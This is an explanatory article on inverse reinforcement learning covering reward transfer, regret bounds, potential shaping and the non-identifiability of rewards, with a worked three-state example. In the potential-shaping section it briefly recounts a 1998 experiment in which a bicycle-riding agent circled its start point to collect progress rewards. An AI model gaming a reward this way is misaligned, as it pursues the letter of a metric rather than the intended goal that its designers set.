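# Inverse reinforcement learning: when a learned reward generalises and transfers

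## Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out an agent's goals from its behaviour. The agent, called the expert, may be a driver, a pilot or a computer program. An IRL method takes a record of what the expert did and produces a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, starting with a reward function and looking for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

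Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, give two main reasons for learning a reward from behaviour. First, rewards are hard to write by hand. A designer who rewards a merging car for matching the speed of the traffic may forget to reward it for keeping a safe gap. Second, a reward should transfer to new circumstances better than the behaviour it produced, because an agent can optimise it again. Engineers have used IRL to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres from a pilot's recorded flights, and to predict the routes of taxi drivers. Since the late 1990s, researchers have studied how far learned rewards can be reused.

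### The Markov decision process

Most of this research models the expert's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). Time runs in steps. At each step the agent is in some state, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a next state, whose probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In symbols, an MDP is a list (𝒮, 𝒜, P, ν, R, γ):

- 𝒮 is the set of states and 𝒜 the set of actions. The pairs (s, a) make up the state-action space.
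- P is the transition law, or dynamics: P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of arriving in s′ after taking action a in state s.
- ν is the starting distribution, the probability of beginning in each state.
- R is the reward function: R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ times its face value.

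Papers differ in what the reward function R depends on. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) define rewards over states alone, but note that their method works just as well with state-action pairs.

A policy π is a rule for acting: π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The value of a policy from a state is the total discounted reward that an agent following it can expect from there on:

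V(s; π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s

Here E is the average over the policy's random choices and the environment's random transitions. Averaging V(s; π) over starting states drawn from ν gives a single score for the policy, J(π).

An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state at once, and every MDP with finitely many states and actions has at least one. Written without a policy, V(s) means this highest value. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

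V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The quantity in square brackets is the action value Q(s, a), which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state the action leads to. In each state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q.

Regret is the value that an agent loses by following π instead of the best policy:

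Regret(π) = max over π′ of J(π′) − J(π)

Many papers call regret "suboptimality". It is written as Regret(π; R, P) when the reward and the transition law matter. Here R is always the true reward, which the expert pursues, not the learner's estimate, R̂. Computing regret requires knowing the true reward, so its use is limited to theorems and simulations. Arora and Doshi note the same requirement for a closely related measure, the difference in value between the expert's policy and the learned one.

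### A three-state example

An MDP with three states, A, B and C, and two actions, left and right, is enough to show most of what can go right and wrong. The agent starts in A, where left leads to B and right leads to C. No action leads out of B or C. The reward is 1 per step in B and 0 everywhere else, and γ = 0.9.

An agent in B collects 1 at every step for ever, an agent in C collects nothing, and an agent in A collects nothing on the first step and then has the value of wherever it goes, discounted once:

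V(B) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

V(C) = 0

V(A) = max(0.9 × 10, 0.9 × 0) = 9

The optimal choice in A is therefore left. An agent that goes right has a regret of 9, and one that tosses a fair coin in A has a regret of 4.5. The choice of action makes no difference in B and C, so there are several optimal policies, all of which go left in A.

### Running the problem backwards

In the forward problem, the learner has a complete MDP and must find an optimal policy. In the inverse problem, the learner has the MDP without its reward, which Abbeel and Ng write as MDP\R, and evidence about the expert. It must find a reward function that accounts for the expert's behaviour.

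The evidence can take two forms, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell treated separately in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In the easier case, the learner knows the expert's whole policy, including what the expert would do in states that rarely or never occur. In the realistic case, it has only a finite set of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. In the three-state example, an expert who starts in A moves left once and then stays in B, so a recording never includes C or reveals what the expert would do there.

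A learner also needs an assumption about how the expert's behaviour depends on the reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call this the model of behaviour. The simplest model assumes that the expert's policy is optimal; a common alternative assumes a noisy expert, who is more likely to choose better actions. Classical methods also assume that the learner knows the transition law P. These assumptions still don't determine a unique reward. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it always belongs to the feasible reward set, the set of all rewards under which the observed policy is optimal.

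### Behavioural cloning

A learner that only wants to act like the expert could skip the reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents two approaches to learning from demonstrations: IRL, which learns a reward, and behavioural cloning, which learns a policy directly. Cloning treats the demonstrations as ordinary training data, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct answer. For a policy that outputs probabilities, the learner chooses π to maximise

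Σ log π(a | s), summed over the demonstrated pairs (s, a)

so that the actions the expert took become as probable as possible.

Cloning needs only state-action pairs, and it can learn skills that nobody knows how to write as a formula. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. IRL requires much more computation. The usual methods guess a reward, solve the whole MDP for it, compare the resulting behaviour with the expert's, adjust the guess and repeat. Arora and Doshi note that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state, and so does the computation needed for each round.

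Cloning's weakness is that its training data cover only the states the expert visited. A small error can take the learner to a state the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow and is more likely to err again. The review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes how mistakes build up in this way. Suppose a clone errs 1% of the time in familiar states, and after its first error never returns to them and gets every later step wrong. Over 100 steps it would make about 37 mistakes on average, compared with one if it recovered immediately from each error.

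A clone's behaviour in an unfamiliar state depends on its design. Abbeel and Ng used a baseline called "mimic the expert", which repeats the expert's action in any state where it has observed the expert act and picks an action at random elsewhere. Lazzati and Metelli similarly define their clone to use the expert's action probabilities in states the expert reaches and equal probabilities for all actions elsewhere. A neural network would extrapolate less predictably. In each case, the training objective contains no information about which actions are good in those unfamiliar states.

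### Generalisation and transfer

People who speak of reusing a reward may have quite different changes in mind, and the difficulties are different too.

In the mildest change, the learner faces the same dynamics as the expert but enters states that are missing from the demonstrations or starts the task somewhere else. Arora and Doshi call good behaviour under these conditions generalisation. Abbeel and Ng point out, for example, that blindly following an expert's recorded trajectory would not work on a highway, because the pattern of traffic is different each time.

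Nothing the agent does in C matters in the three-state example, so the example can't show the harm of poor generalisation. The agent's choice there does matter if left leads from C to B while right stays in C. An expert who starts in A still never visits C. A learner who starts in C and optimises the true reward leaves at once and earns 9. A clone that picks at random in C eventually leaves and earns about 8.2, but a clone that happens to extrapolate in favour of right stays there for ever and earns nothing.

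An optimal policy is optimal from every state, so a learner that knew the expert's optimal policy in full could copy it from any starting point under the same dynamics and perform just as well. The difficulty arises only because the demonstrations are incomplete. A learned reward therefore helps with generalisation only to the extent that it fills the gaps better than a copied policy does.

New dynamics are a harder test. A learned reward transfers if optimising it again under a different transition law produces good behaviour. If the controls in A are swapped in the original example, so that left leads to C and right leads to B, the copied policy goes left, arrives in C and earns 0. A learner that optimises the true reward under the new law compares 0.9 × 0 for left with 0.9 × 10 for right, goes right and earns 9, as before.

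The clone copied the expert perfectly, yet its regret is 9, which is all there was to gain. More demonstrations under the old controls would not have helped, since they would only have confirmed that the expert goes left. The clone disagrees with the new optimal policy in just one of the three states. Arora and Doshi warn against judging a learned policy by how often its actions match the right ones, because a single state can decide the whole task.

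The comparison favoured the reward in two ways. The learner had the true reward, whereas a real learner would have an estimate. It also knew the new transition law or could learn it by trial. A reward does not specify how to act, so the learner must solve the new MDP to get a policy from it.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the idea into a definition. Take a set of transition laws and a tolerance ε. A learned reward R̂ is ε-transferable to the set if, for every law P′ in it,

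Regret(π̂; R, P′) ≤ ε, where π̂ is optimal for R̂ under P′

The learner plans with R̂, and the resulting policy is evaluated under the true reward R. The same ε must hold for every transition law in the set, so R̂ fails if the bound is broken under even one. R̂ can differ from R as long as it leads to good behaviour. In the paper's setting, a bonus for randomness makes the optimal policy unique. Without that bonus, R̂ may have several optimal policies, and a guarantee has to cover any the learner might pick.

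In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) also measure success by the worst regret over a set of dynamics. They have in mind a robotics laboratory that changes the mass or friction of the objects a robot handles, or a driving simulator that changes the road conditions. These changes are easy to make, but each new demonstration takes a skilled human operator's time. A reward that transfers would save the laboratory from collecting new demonstrations for every condition.

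Lazzati and Metelli let the starting state, transition law and discount factor all differ from the expert's, and add a cost limit that the expert never had to respect. A copied policy may break that limit. When they ran their cloned policy in new simulated environments without a cost limit, its behaviour could be close to meaningless, whether or not the starting state had changed.

All of these definitions keep the set of states fixed. If the new environment has states that the old one lacked, neither a table of actions nor a table of rewards has entries for them. Arora and Doshi expect that a learner would only need to extend its reward to the new states, whereas it might have to discard a policy. That is plausible when the reward depends on features, meaning measurable properties that old and new states share. In travel, according to the review *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026),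 a reward for certain types of road, or for safety, also applies to streets the traveller has never used, and a planner can combine it with a new destination or a changed road network. The review's condition is that the reward must reflect a stable preference. If a driver avoided the main road because it was jammed when the data were recorded, the data may look the same as if the driver disliked main roads. A reward learned from those data would send the driver down side streets even in a city without traffic.

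## 1998: Why an accurate reward carries over to new situations

The idea that a reward can still apply when circumstances change is as old as IRL, which Russell (1998) introduced in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, a three-page paper for a conference on learning theory. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the point that a reward function is inherently more transferable than the observed agent's policy. They explain that even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, is likely to make a learned policy unusable and that there is no straightforward way to revise it, whereas the reward needs no revision.

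Six years later, Abbeel and Ng called the reward, rather than the policy or the value function, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They presented this as a presupposition of all reinforcement learning, not as a result. Villin and colleagues still hold this view in 2026, but they qualify it by saying that a reward can transfer "in principle".

Swapping the controls in the three-state example changed the optimal action but not the reward. If both actions in A led to C, the value of A would fall from 9 to 0, but the reward would stay the same. Values and policies depend on both the reward and the dynamics, so a change in the dynamics can alter them while leaving the reward unchanged.

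A short proof limits the loss that errors in a learned reward can cause in a new environment, provided the errors are small on every state-action pair.

### The regret bound

Let ε be the maximum error of the learned reward:

ε = max over s, a of | R̂(s, a) − R(s, a) |

Write V(s; π, R) for the value of policy π from state s when R supplies the rewards, and fix any transition law. The proof begins with a single policy π under the two rewards. The path that an agent takes depends on its policy and on the transition law, but not on the reward. The agent therefore follows the same paths with the same probabilities in both cases. Only the payments differ, by at most ε at each step, so

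| V(s; π, R̂) − V(s; π, R) | ≤ ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

Now let π* be optimal for the true reward R, and π̂ optimal for the learned reward R̂. The loss from using π̂ splits into three parts:

V(s; π*, R) − V(s; π̂, R) =

- [ V(s; π*, R) − V(s; π*, R̂) ]
- + [ V(s; π*, R̂) − V(s; π̂, R̂) ]
- + [ V(s; π̂, R̂) − V(s; π̂, R) ]

The top and bottom lines each compare one policy under two rewards, so each is at most ε/(1 − γ). The middle line is zero or negative, because no policy beats π̂ under R̂. Adding them up and averaging over the starting states gives

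Regret(π̂; R, P) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)

The single-policy step is part of a standard result called the simulation lemma, which limits how far a policy's value can shift when both the rewards and the transition probabilities are slightly wrong. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the lemma to Kearns and Singh's 2002 work on exploration. They obtain the factor of 2 with the same three-part split and note that similar results are common in IRL. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) restates the lemma and writes out the maximum over all state-action pairs.

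Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a version for IRL that also covers agents that receive a bonus for randomness. The bonus is the same under both rewards, so it cancels. Their bound is twice the maximum error because they scale all values by 1 − γ.

The proof does not use the particular values of P or ν, so the bound holds for every transition law and starting distribution, including those nobody considered when the learner estimated R̂. One property of the learned reward therefore accounts for both generalisation and transfer.

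The bound does depend on the discount factor. It is 20ε when γ = 0.9 and 200ε when γ = 0.99, so to guarantee a regret of at most 1, the error can be at most 0.05 in the first case and 0.005 in the second. A reward reused in a task with a longer horizon must therefore be more accurate to give the same guarantee.

The other part of the simulation lemma gives a fair comparison with copying. Suppose the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the dynamics change from P to P′. For each state-action pair, add up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all next states, and let ε_P be the largest total. Lobel and Parr show that a fixed policy's value then shifts by at most

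1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − ε_P/2))

The same three-part split applies here, so a perfect copy of the expert's optimal policy has a regret of at most twice this amount when used under P′.

If ε_P = 0.01, at most half a percent of the probability moves to different next states. The copied policy then loses at most 0.86 out of a possible 10 when γ = 0.9, and at most about 66 out of a possible 100 when γ = 0.99. So a copied policy still performs well after slight changes in the dynamics when the horizon is short, and Arora and Doshi's warning applies mainly to long tasks. The guarantee for the copied policy weakens as the dynamics move away from the expert's, while the guarantee for the reward doesn't depend on the expert's dynamics.

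### The bound in the three-state example

Suppose the learner estimates the reward in A correctly but underestimates it in B and overestimates it in C by the same amount, so that R̂(B) = 1 − ε and R̂(C) = ε. An agent in A that plans with R̂ compares 9(1 − ε) for left with 9ε for right.

| ε | Left, by R̂ | Right, by R̂ | Choice | Actual regret | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.1 | 0.9 | left | 0 | 2 |
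| 0.4 | 5.4 | 3.6 | left | 0 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | either | 0 or 9 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 3.6 | 5.4 | right | 9 | 12 |

The regret stays at zero until the ranking of the two actions reverses, just above ε = 0.5, and then jumps to 9. The bound is 10 at that point. It rises steadily because it has to hold for every MDP with this discount factor, including some where the ranking reverses at a much smaller ε.

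A different transition law changes the loss but not the bound. Suppose left now leads to B with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.3, and both otherwise lead to C. Under the true reward, left is worth 7.2 and right 2.7. The choice again switches to right just above ε = 0.5, but choosing right loses only 4.5.

The gap between 9 and 10 arises because R̂ is exact in A. If R̂ also assigns −ε to the action left in A and +ε to the action right, the agent compares 9 − 10ε with 10ε. These are equal at ε = 0.45, where an agent that breaks the tie by choosing right loses 9. The bound is also 9, so no smaller bound could hold for all MDPs with γ = 0.9.

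A small maximum error guarantees low regret, but regret can also be low when the error is large. Adding 5 to the reward of every pair gives a maximum error of 5 and a regret bound of 100, but the optimal policies stay the same, so the regret is zero. Arora and Doshi object to comparing rewards directly for this reason, and since 2020 researchers have developed distances that are unaffected by such harmless differences.

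### Errors where the expert never went

The guarantee covers every pair, including those that never appear in a demonstration. Suppose R̂ is exact everywhere except in C, where R̂(C) = 2 instead of 0. The expert goes left in A and stays in B, so R̂ has no error on any pair the expert visits. An agent that optimises R̂ compares 0.9 × 10 = 9 for left with 0.9 × 20 = 18 for right, so it goes right, stays in C and loses 9 relative to the expert.

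The maximum error is 2 and the bound is 40, so the theorem still holds, but accuracy on the expert's own path is not enough. Arora and Doshi make the same point more generally, noting that two rewards that differ on only a few pairs can still produce very different behaviour.

In this example, a learner that knows the dynamics and assumes an optimal expert can use the demonstrations to reject R̂, because an expert who valued C at 2 per step would have gone right. An expert's choices carry some information about the options the expert turned down.

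The demonstrations don't provide that information if the expert couldn't reach C. Suppose both actions in A led to B during the demonstrations. The expert would end up in B whatever the reward in C, so R̂(C) = 2 fits the demonstrations as well as the true reward does. If right later leads to C, the learner goes there and loses 9. According to Villin and colleagues, no number of demonstrations under the same dynamics can reveal changes to the reward in unreachable states.

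### Average error

Machine learning methods usually control an average error over their training data, not a maximum over everything. To see what an average can guarantee, it helps to rewrite the value of a policy in terms of visiting frequencies. The visiting frequency of a pair is the discounted share of time that a policy spends on it:

d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [ Pr(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ Pr(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + … ]

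These frequencies add up to 1 over all pairs. Dividing by 1 − γ turns the average reward under them into the policy's value, so

| J(π; R̂) − J(π; R) | ≤ (1 / (1 − γ)) Σ d_π(s, a) | R̂(s, a) − R(s, a) |

The average that counts is therefore weighted by the visits of the policy under evaluation. The data supply an average with different weights, the visiting frequencies d_D in the demonstrations. Call that average error ē. Converting one average into the other brings in a ratio:

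C(π) = max over s, a of d_π(s, a) / d_D(s, a)

Regret(π̂; R, P) ≤ [ C(π*) + C(π̂) ] × ē / (1 − γ)

If π̂ visits a pair missing from the data, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. This happens when R̂(C) = 2. The average error is 0, but the new policy spends 90% of its discounted time in C, where the expert spends none.

Suppose the expert slips and goes right 1% of the time. C then has a frequency of 0.009 in the data and 0.9 under a policy that always goes right, a ratio of 100. For the optimal policy, the ratio is about 1.01. The error of 2 in C averages 0.018 over the data, and the bound on regret is about 18. Lowering the bound to 1 would require an average error of about 0.001. Under the maximum-error bound, an error of at most 0.05 on every pair would be enough.

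New dynamics can make the ratio worse, because d_π then depends on the new transition law while d_D still depends on the old one. Swapping the controls gives even the correct policy a ratio of 100, because it always goes right in A, which the expert did only by accident. A guarantee based on average error must therefore be rechecked for each new environment, unlike the maximum-error bound.

Optimisation adds to the difficulty. The planner looks for the policy with the highest total of R̂, which favours pairs whose reward R̂ overstates. An average over the expert's data says little about these pairs if the expert avoided them. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, show that the problem is much smaller if R̂ never overstates the true reward. Their result allows for imperfect policies, but its core is a chain of three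 inequalities:

J(π̂; R) ≥ J(π̂; R̂) ≥ J(π*; R̂) ≥ J(π*; R) − (the error in the value of π*)

The left-hand inequality holds because R̂ is nowhere above R, and the middle one holds because π̂ is optimal for R̂. R̂ then needs to be accurate only along one optimal policy, not along every policy the planner might pick. Setting R̂(C) = 2 breaks the condition, but the equally large error R̂(C) = −2 satisfies it, and the agent still goes left.

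Zhao and colleagues obtain such a reward by subtracting a penalty that is larger where data are scarce. The number of recorded episodes sufficient for their guarantee grows with an averaged form of the ratio of visiting frequencies.

Never overstating the true reward protects less well against new dynamics. Suppose R̂ is exact except that it assigns −10 to the action right in A. It never overstates the true reward, and it is accurate along the expert's path. After the controls are swapped, going right to B is worth −10 + 9 = −1 under R̂, and going left to C is worth 0. The agent goes left and gets 9 less than it could have. R̂ still has to be accurate along only one policy, but that policy must now be optimal in the new environment, and it may rely on actions the expert never took.

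### Conditions of the guarantee

The maximum-error bound compares R̂ and R at each state-action pair, so the new environment must have the same states and actions. Shared features may supply a reward for a new state or action, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this reward is accurate.

The proof also assumes that the planner finds an optimal policy for R̂. If the planner instead falls short by ε′, the middle line of the split can be as large as ε′, and the bound becomes

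Regret ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ) + ε′

If the planner works from a wrong model of the new dynamics, Lobel and Parr's result limits how much value the agent can lose. With an exact reward between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and a model that misplaces half a percent of the probability, the loss can reach 0.86. The same limit applies to a copied policy after an equally small change in the dynamics, because in both cases the agent has a policy that is optimal for slightly wrong dynamics.

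R must also include everything that matters in the new environment. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) warn that reinforcement learning agents are indifferent to anything a reward function leaves out. They add that people easily forget preferences that their surroundings already satisfy.

Suppose that going right in A breaks something, with a penalty of 20, and that R̂ omits this penalty. Under the original controls, the omission is harmless because the agent goes left anyway. Under the swapped controls, an agent following R̂ goes right, for a true total of −20 + 9 = −11. Going left would have earned 0. The omission is an error of 20 under the theorem, so the guarantee is very weak here. But a designer who measures error only against the features in the model would see no error.

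Abbeel and Ng consider a related case in which the true reward is a weighted sum of known features plus a remainder that the features can't express. Their method does worse than the expert by at most a constant times the largest remainder in any state. This result concerns the expert's own environment, but as before, the limit depends on a maximum because a policy may spend nearly all its time where the remainder is largest.

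Finally, the proof assumes that the reward for a pair stays the same when the dynamics change. Arora and Doshi's definition of an MDP also allows rewards of the form R(s, a, s′), which depend on the state where the agent arrives. The expected reward for a pair is then

R_P(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′)

and it changes with P. Suppose the agent receives a single payment of 10 on arriving in B from A, in addition to the usual reward. A learner that stores rewards by state and action records 10 for left in A and 0 for right, which is exactly correct under the original controls. After the swap, its table rates left at 10 and right at 9. The agent goes left to C and earns nothing, when going right would have earned 10 + 9 = 19.

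Storing the reward by state, action and next state solves this problem, but the maximum error then has to cover all such triples, including transitions that had zero probability under the old law. For example, no demonstration under the old controls could have shown going left from A and arriving in C, but the new environment may produce that transition at the first step.

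## 1999 to 2000: Many rewards explain the same behaviour

The regret bound requires a learned reward that is close to the true one on every state-action pair. Two papers by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify such a reward. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), written with Daishi Harada, they described a way to change a reward without ever altering the optimal policies. A year later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal and found a large set of them, a problem they called degeneracy. The ambiguity remains even if the learner knows the expert's whole policy and the exact transition law, so more demonstrations of the same kind can't remove it.

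### Potential shaping

The 1999 paper was about ordinary reinforcement learning. Designers often add small rewards for progress so that an agent doesn't have to find a distant goal by chance, but these rewards can lead to unintended behaviour. Klassen (2016) describes in lecture slides a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

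Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy is to give each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to reward the agent for changes in potential:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent that rides in a circle then pays back on the way home what it gained on the way out. To see why the change is harmless in general, add up the extra rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, discounting each one as usual:

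[ γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) ] + γ[ γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) ] + γ²[ γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂) ] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If Φ is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, so the whole sum is −Φ(s₀).

Potential shaping lowers the value of every policy from state s by the same amount, Φ(s), under any transition law, because the agent's choices do not affect where it starts. The optimal policies therefore stay the same, and so does the regret of every other policy. For example, when γ = 0.9, adding 5 to every reward is potential shaping with Φ = −50 everywhere.

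Klassen points out that the optimal value function V is an especially helpful potential. With Φ = V, the optimal value of every state becomes zero, so the agent only has to compare immediate rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell approximated V in a grid world where each step cost 1 and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8. They roughly estimated the number of steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. But a potential that makes learning easy can make a reward useless for transfer, as the three-state example will show.

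### The sense in which shaping is necessary

The 1999 theorem also has a converse, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates in full. If a designer adds a fixed term F(s, a, s′) to the reward and no potential Φ produces it, then for some transition law and some reward R, no policy that is optimal for R + F is optimal for R. So potential shaping is the only safe addition for a designer who knows neither the dynamics nor the original reward.

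Many other additions to the reward are safe in a particular MDP. Subtracting 1 from the reward for going right in A isn't potential shaping, but it does no harm in the three-state example because the agent goes left anyway. The same penalty would do harm if the true reward were 0 in B and 0.05 in C. Going right would then be worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, but the penalty would make the agent go left and earn nothing.

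Doubling every reward also preserves the optimal policies under all dynamics. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns a single added term F that must preserve the optimal policies for every R. Doubling R adds R itself, so the added term changes with R.

The original proof assumed that the designer knew nothing about the dynamics, so any action might lead from any state to any other. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) weakened this assumption by allowing the designer to know that some transitions are impossible, for instance that an agent in a grid can't jump between distant squares. Shaping with a bounded potential is still the only safe addition to the reward, provided that whenever a state has two possible successors, different actions could lead to them.

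### When a policy is optimal

In their 2000 paper, Ng and Russell start from the expert's policy and ask which rewards fit it. They assume the reward depends only on the state, so R is a list of n numbers, one per state. They relabel the actions so that the expert's choice in every state is called a₁. Let P_a be the table of transition probabilities for action a, with one row for each current state and one column for each next state.

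The expert's values satisfy V = R + γP_a₁V, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Rearranging gives

V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is less than 1.

A policy is optimal exactly when no change of action in a single state would improve it. The reward for being in a state is the same whatever the agent does there, so it cancels from the comparison, and only the values of the next states matter. In the derivation that Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lay out, this gives P_a₁V ≥ P_aV, entry by entry, for every other action a. Substituting the formula for V produces Ng and Russell's condition:

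(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a₁

Each row is a linear inequality in R that compares the expert's action with one alternative in one state, so n states and k actions give n(k − 1) inequalities. Amin and Singh (2016) note in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if R also has upper and lower limits, the set of feasible rewards is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides.

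In the three-state example, going left from A leads to B and going right leads to C. The row for A in P_left − P_right is therefore (0, 1, −1). The rows for B and C are zero, because both actions have the same effect there. An agent in B or C stays for ever, so V(B) = 10R(B) and V(C) = 10R(C). The whole condition reduces to

R(B) ≥ R(C)

The expert's policy shows only that B is at least as good as C. R(A) can be any number, because the agent collects that reward once whatever it does. A reward of zero everywhere is always consistent with the expert's policy. Requiring that policy to be the only optimal one would exclude the zero reward, but Vaidyanath's review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that rewards arbitrarily close to zero would still qualify.

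Some behaviour fits almost no reward of this form. Suppose that a person can stay in either of two rooms but changes rooms at every step. If one room had a higher reward, the person would do better to stay there, so only equal rewards make this behaviour optimal. In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) distinguish problems like this one, where every reward that makes the expert's policy optimal ties the expert's action with another in at least one state, from problems where some reward makes the expert's action strictly best in every state. In the second kind of problem, infinitely many rewards do this, even if rewards that differ only in scale count as one. Some non-zero reward always makes the expert's policy optimal, because giving every state the same non-zero reward makes all policies optimal, so a third case they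 list, in which no non-zero reward does, can't occur.

The set is larger still when rewards can depend on actions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe every change to a reward that preserves the optimal policies in one fixed environment. For rewards on state-action pairs, their result amounts to a recipe. Choose any number Ψ(s) for each state, and a penalty c(s, a) that is zero for the expert's actions and zero or more for all others. Then set

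R̂(s, a) = Ψ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Ψ(s′) − c(s, a)

The expert's policy is optimal for this reward, with Ψ as its value function, and every feasible reward has this form. If the expert takes one action in each state, this form has n free values and n(k − 1) free penalties, for a total of nk, which is also the number of entries in the reward. The only constraint from the expert's policy is that the penalties cannot be negative.

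### Linear programs that pick one reward

Ng and Russell needed a rule for choosing one reward from this set. They preferred rewards under which the expert's action beats the next best action by a wide margin, and among those they preferred small rewards. For a finite set of states, the learner maximises

Σ over s of [ the smallest margin of a₁ over any other action in s ] − λ Σ over s of | R(s) |

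subject to the optimality condition and an upper limit R_max on the size of each reward. The margin in state s is the entry for s in the left-hand side of the condition. The limit is necessary because doubling R would otherwise double the margin without end. The problem is a linear program, a type of optimisation that computers solve efficiently.

The size penalty λ pushes most rewards to exactly zero. Vaidyanath reports that Ng and Russell found a threshold for λ, above which the program returns the zero reward and below which the solution is bounded away from zero. They suggested setting λ just under the threshold, which gives the simplest reward that still explains some of the behaviour.

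In the three-state example with R_max = 1, the program maximises

10[ R(B) − R(C) ] − λ( |R(A)| + |R(B)| + |R(C)| )

For any λ below the threshold of 10, the solution is R(A) = 0, R(B) = 1 and R(C) = −1. The program correctly rewards B but also penalises C, where the true reward is 0, because this widens the margin.

That mistake has no effect until the dynamics change. Suppose that left now keeps the agent in A, while right leads to B with probability 0.1 and to C with probability 0.9. Under the true reward, going right is worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9 and staying is worth 0, so the agent should go right. Under the learned reward, going right is worth 0.9 × (1 − 9) = −7.2, so the agent stays in A. A wide margin makes the expert's choices look much better than the alternatives, which they may not have been.

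For large or continuous state spaces, Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s). Values are then linear in the weights, so the learner can still use a linear program, which checks the optimality condition only on a sample of states. The features may be unable to express a reward that fits the expert exactly, so the program allows violations of the condition but counts them double.

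Their third program works from recorded trajectories. It starts with one random policy and looks for reward weights that make the expert's estimated value exceed that policy's. The learner then finds an optimal policy for the resulting reward, adds that policy to the comparison set and solves the program again. The method needs a simulator and a way of finding an optimal policy for any proposed reward, but not an explicit table of transition probabilities.

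### The grid and mountain-car experiments

Ng and Russell tested the programs on small problems. In one, an agent moved across a 5 × 5 grid from the lower-left square towards the upper-right square, the only one with a reward. Each move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), an introduction to IRL, reproduces their finding that the estimated reward becomes simpler as λ increases.

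The mountain-car problem has a continuous state, the position and velocity of a car that must reach the top of a hill. The true reward is −1 per step until the car arrives. The learner built its reward from 26 bell-shaped functions of position alone. A third experiment used the trajectory method on a continuous version of the grid, a square with a reward of 1 in one corner region and noisy moves of length 0.2.

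Shaz-5 implemented all three in a public code repository, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, and described the results qualitatively. The reward recovered in the 5 × 5 grid closely approximated the true one, the mountain-car reward captured the structure of the true reward, and the continuous grid gave reasonable solutions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) gives figures for a newer method on a 16 × 16 grid where 10% of moves were random. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true reward, where 1 means the two are proportional and a random guess scores about 0. The optimal policy for the recovered reward matched the true optimal policy in 94% of states, and the computation took 1.65 seconds.

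All of these comparisons used the expert's own dynamics. The grids had a single rewarded square, which suits a method that favours rewards with few non-zero entries, so success on them is weak evidence that favouring such rewards would recover the true reward in other problems.

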